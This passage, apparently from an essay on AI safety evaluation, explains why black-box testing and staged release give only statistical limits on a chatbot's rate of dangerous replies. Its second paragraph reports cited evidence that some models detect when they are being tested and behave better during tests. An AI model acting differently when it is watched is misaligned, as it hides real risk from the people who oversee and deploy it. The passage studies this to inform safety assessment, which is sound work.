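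A popular chatbot could pass ordinary testing and still fail many times a day. Suppose testers run 10,000 independent conversations and find no dangerous reply. They can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in 10,000. If the chatbot has ten million conversations a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 dangerous replies. Explaining a few of the safe replies would not lower this limit.

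The calculation also depends on the test conversations resembling real ones. This is harder to achieve for a general-purpose model than for a car or a ventilator, because people use it for purposes that nobody listed in advance. Srivastava also cites evidence that some models can detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves better during tests would create a gap between testing and use that black-box tests cannot measure.

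A company can narrow the gap by releasing a model to a small group first and monitoring its conversations. A million real conversations without a dangerous reply would lower the upper limit on the rate of such replies to about three in a million. But the early users may differ from later ones, and the limit is reliable only if the monitoring catches dangerous replies when they occur.

A staged release also finds failures by letting them happen. That may be acceptable for a wrong answer about train times, but not for a failure that could kill many people. In that case, the company would need strong evidence of safety before anyone uses the system.
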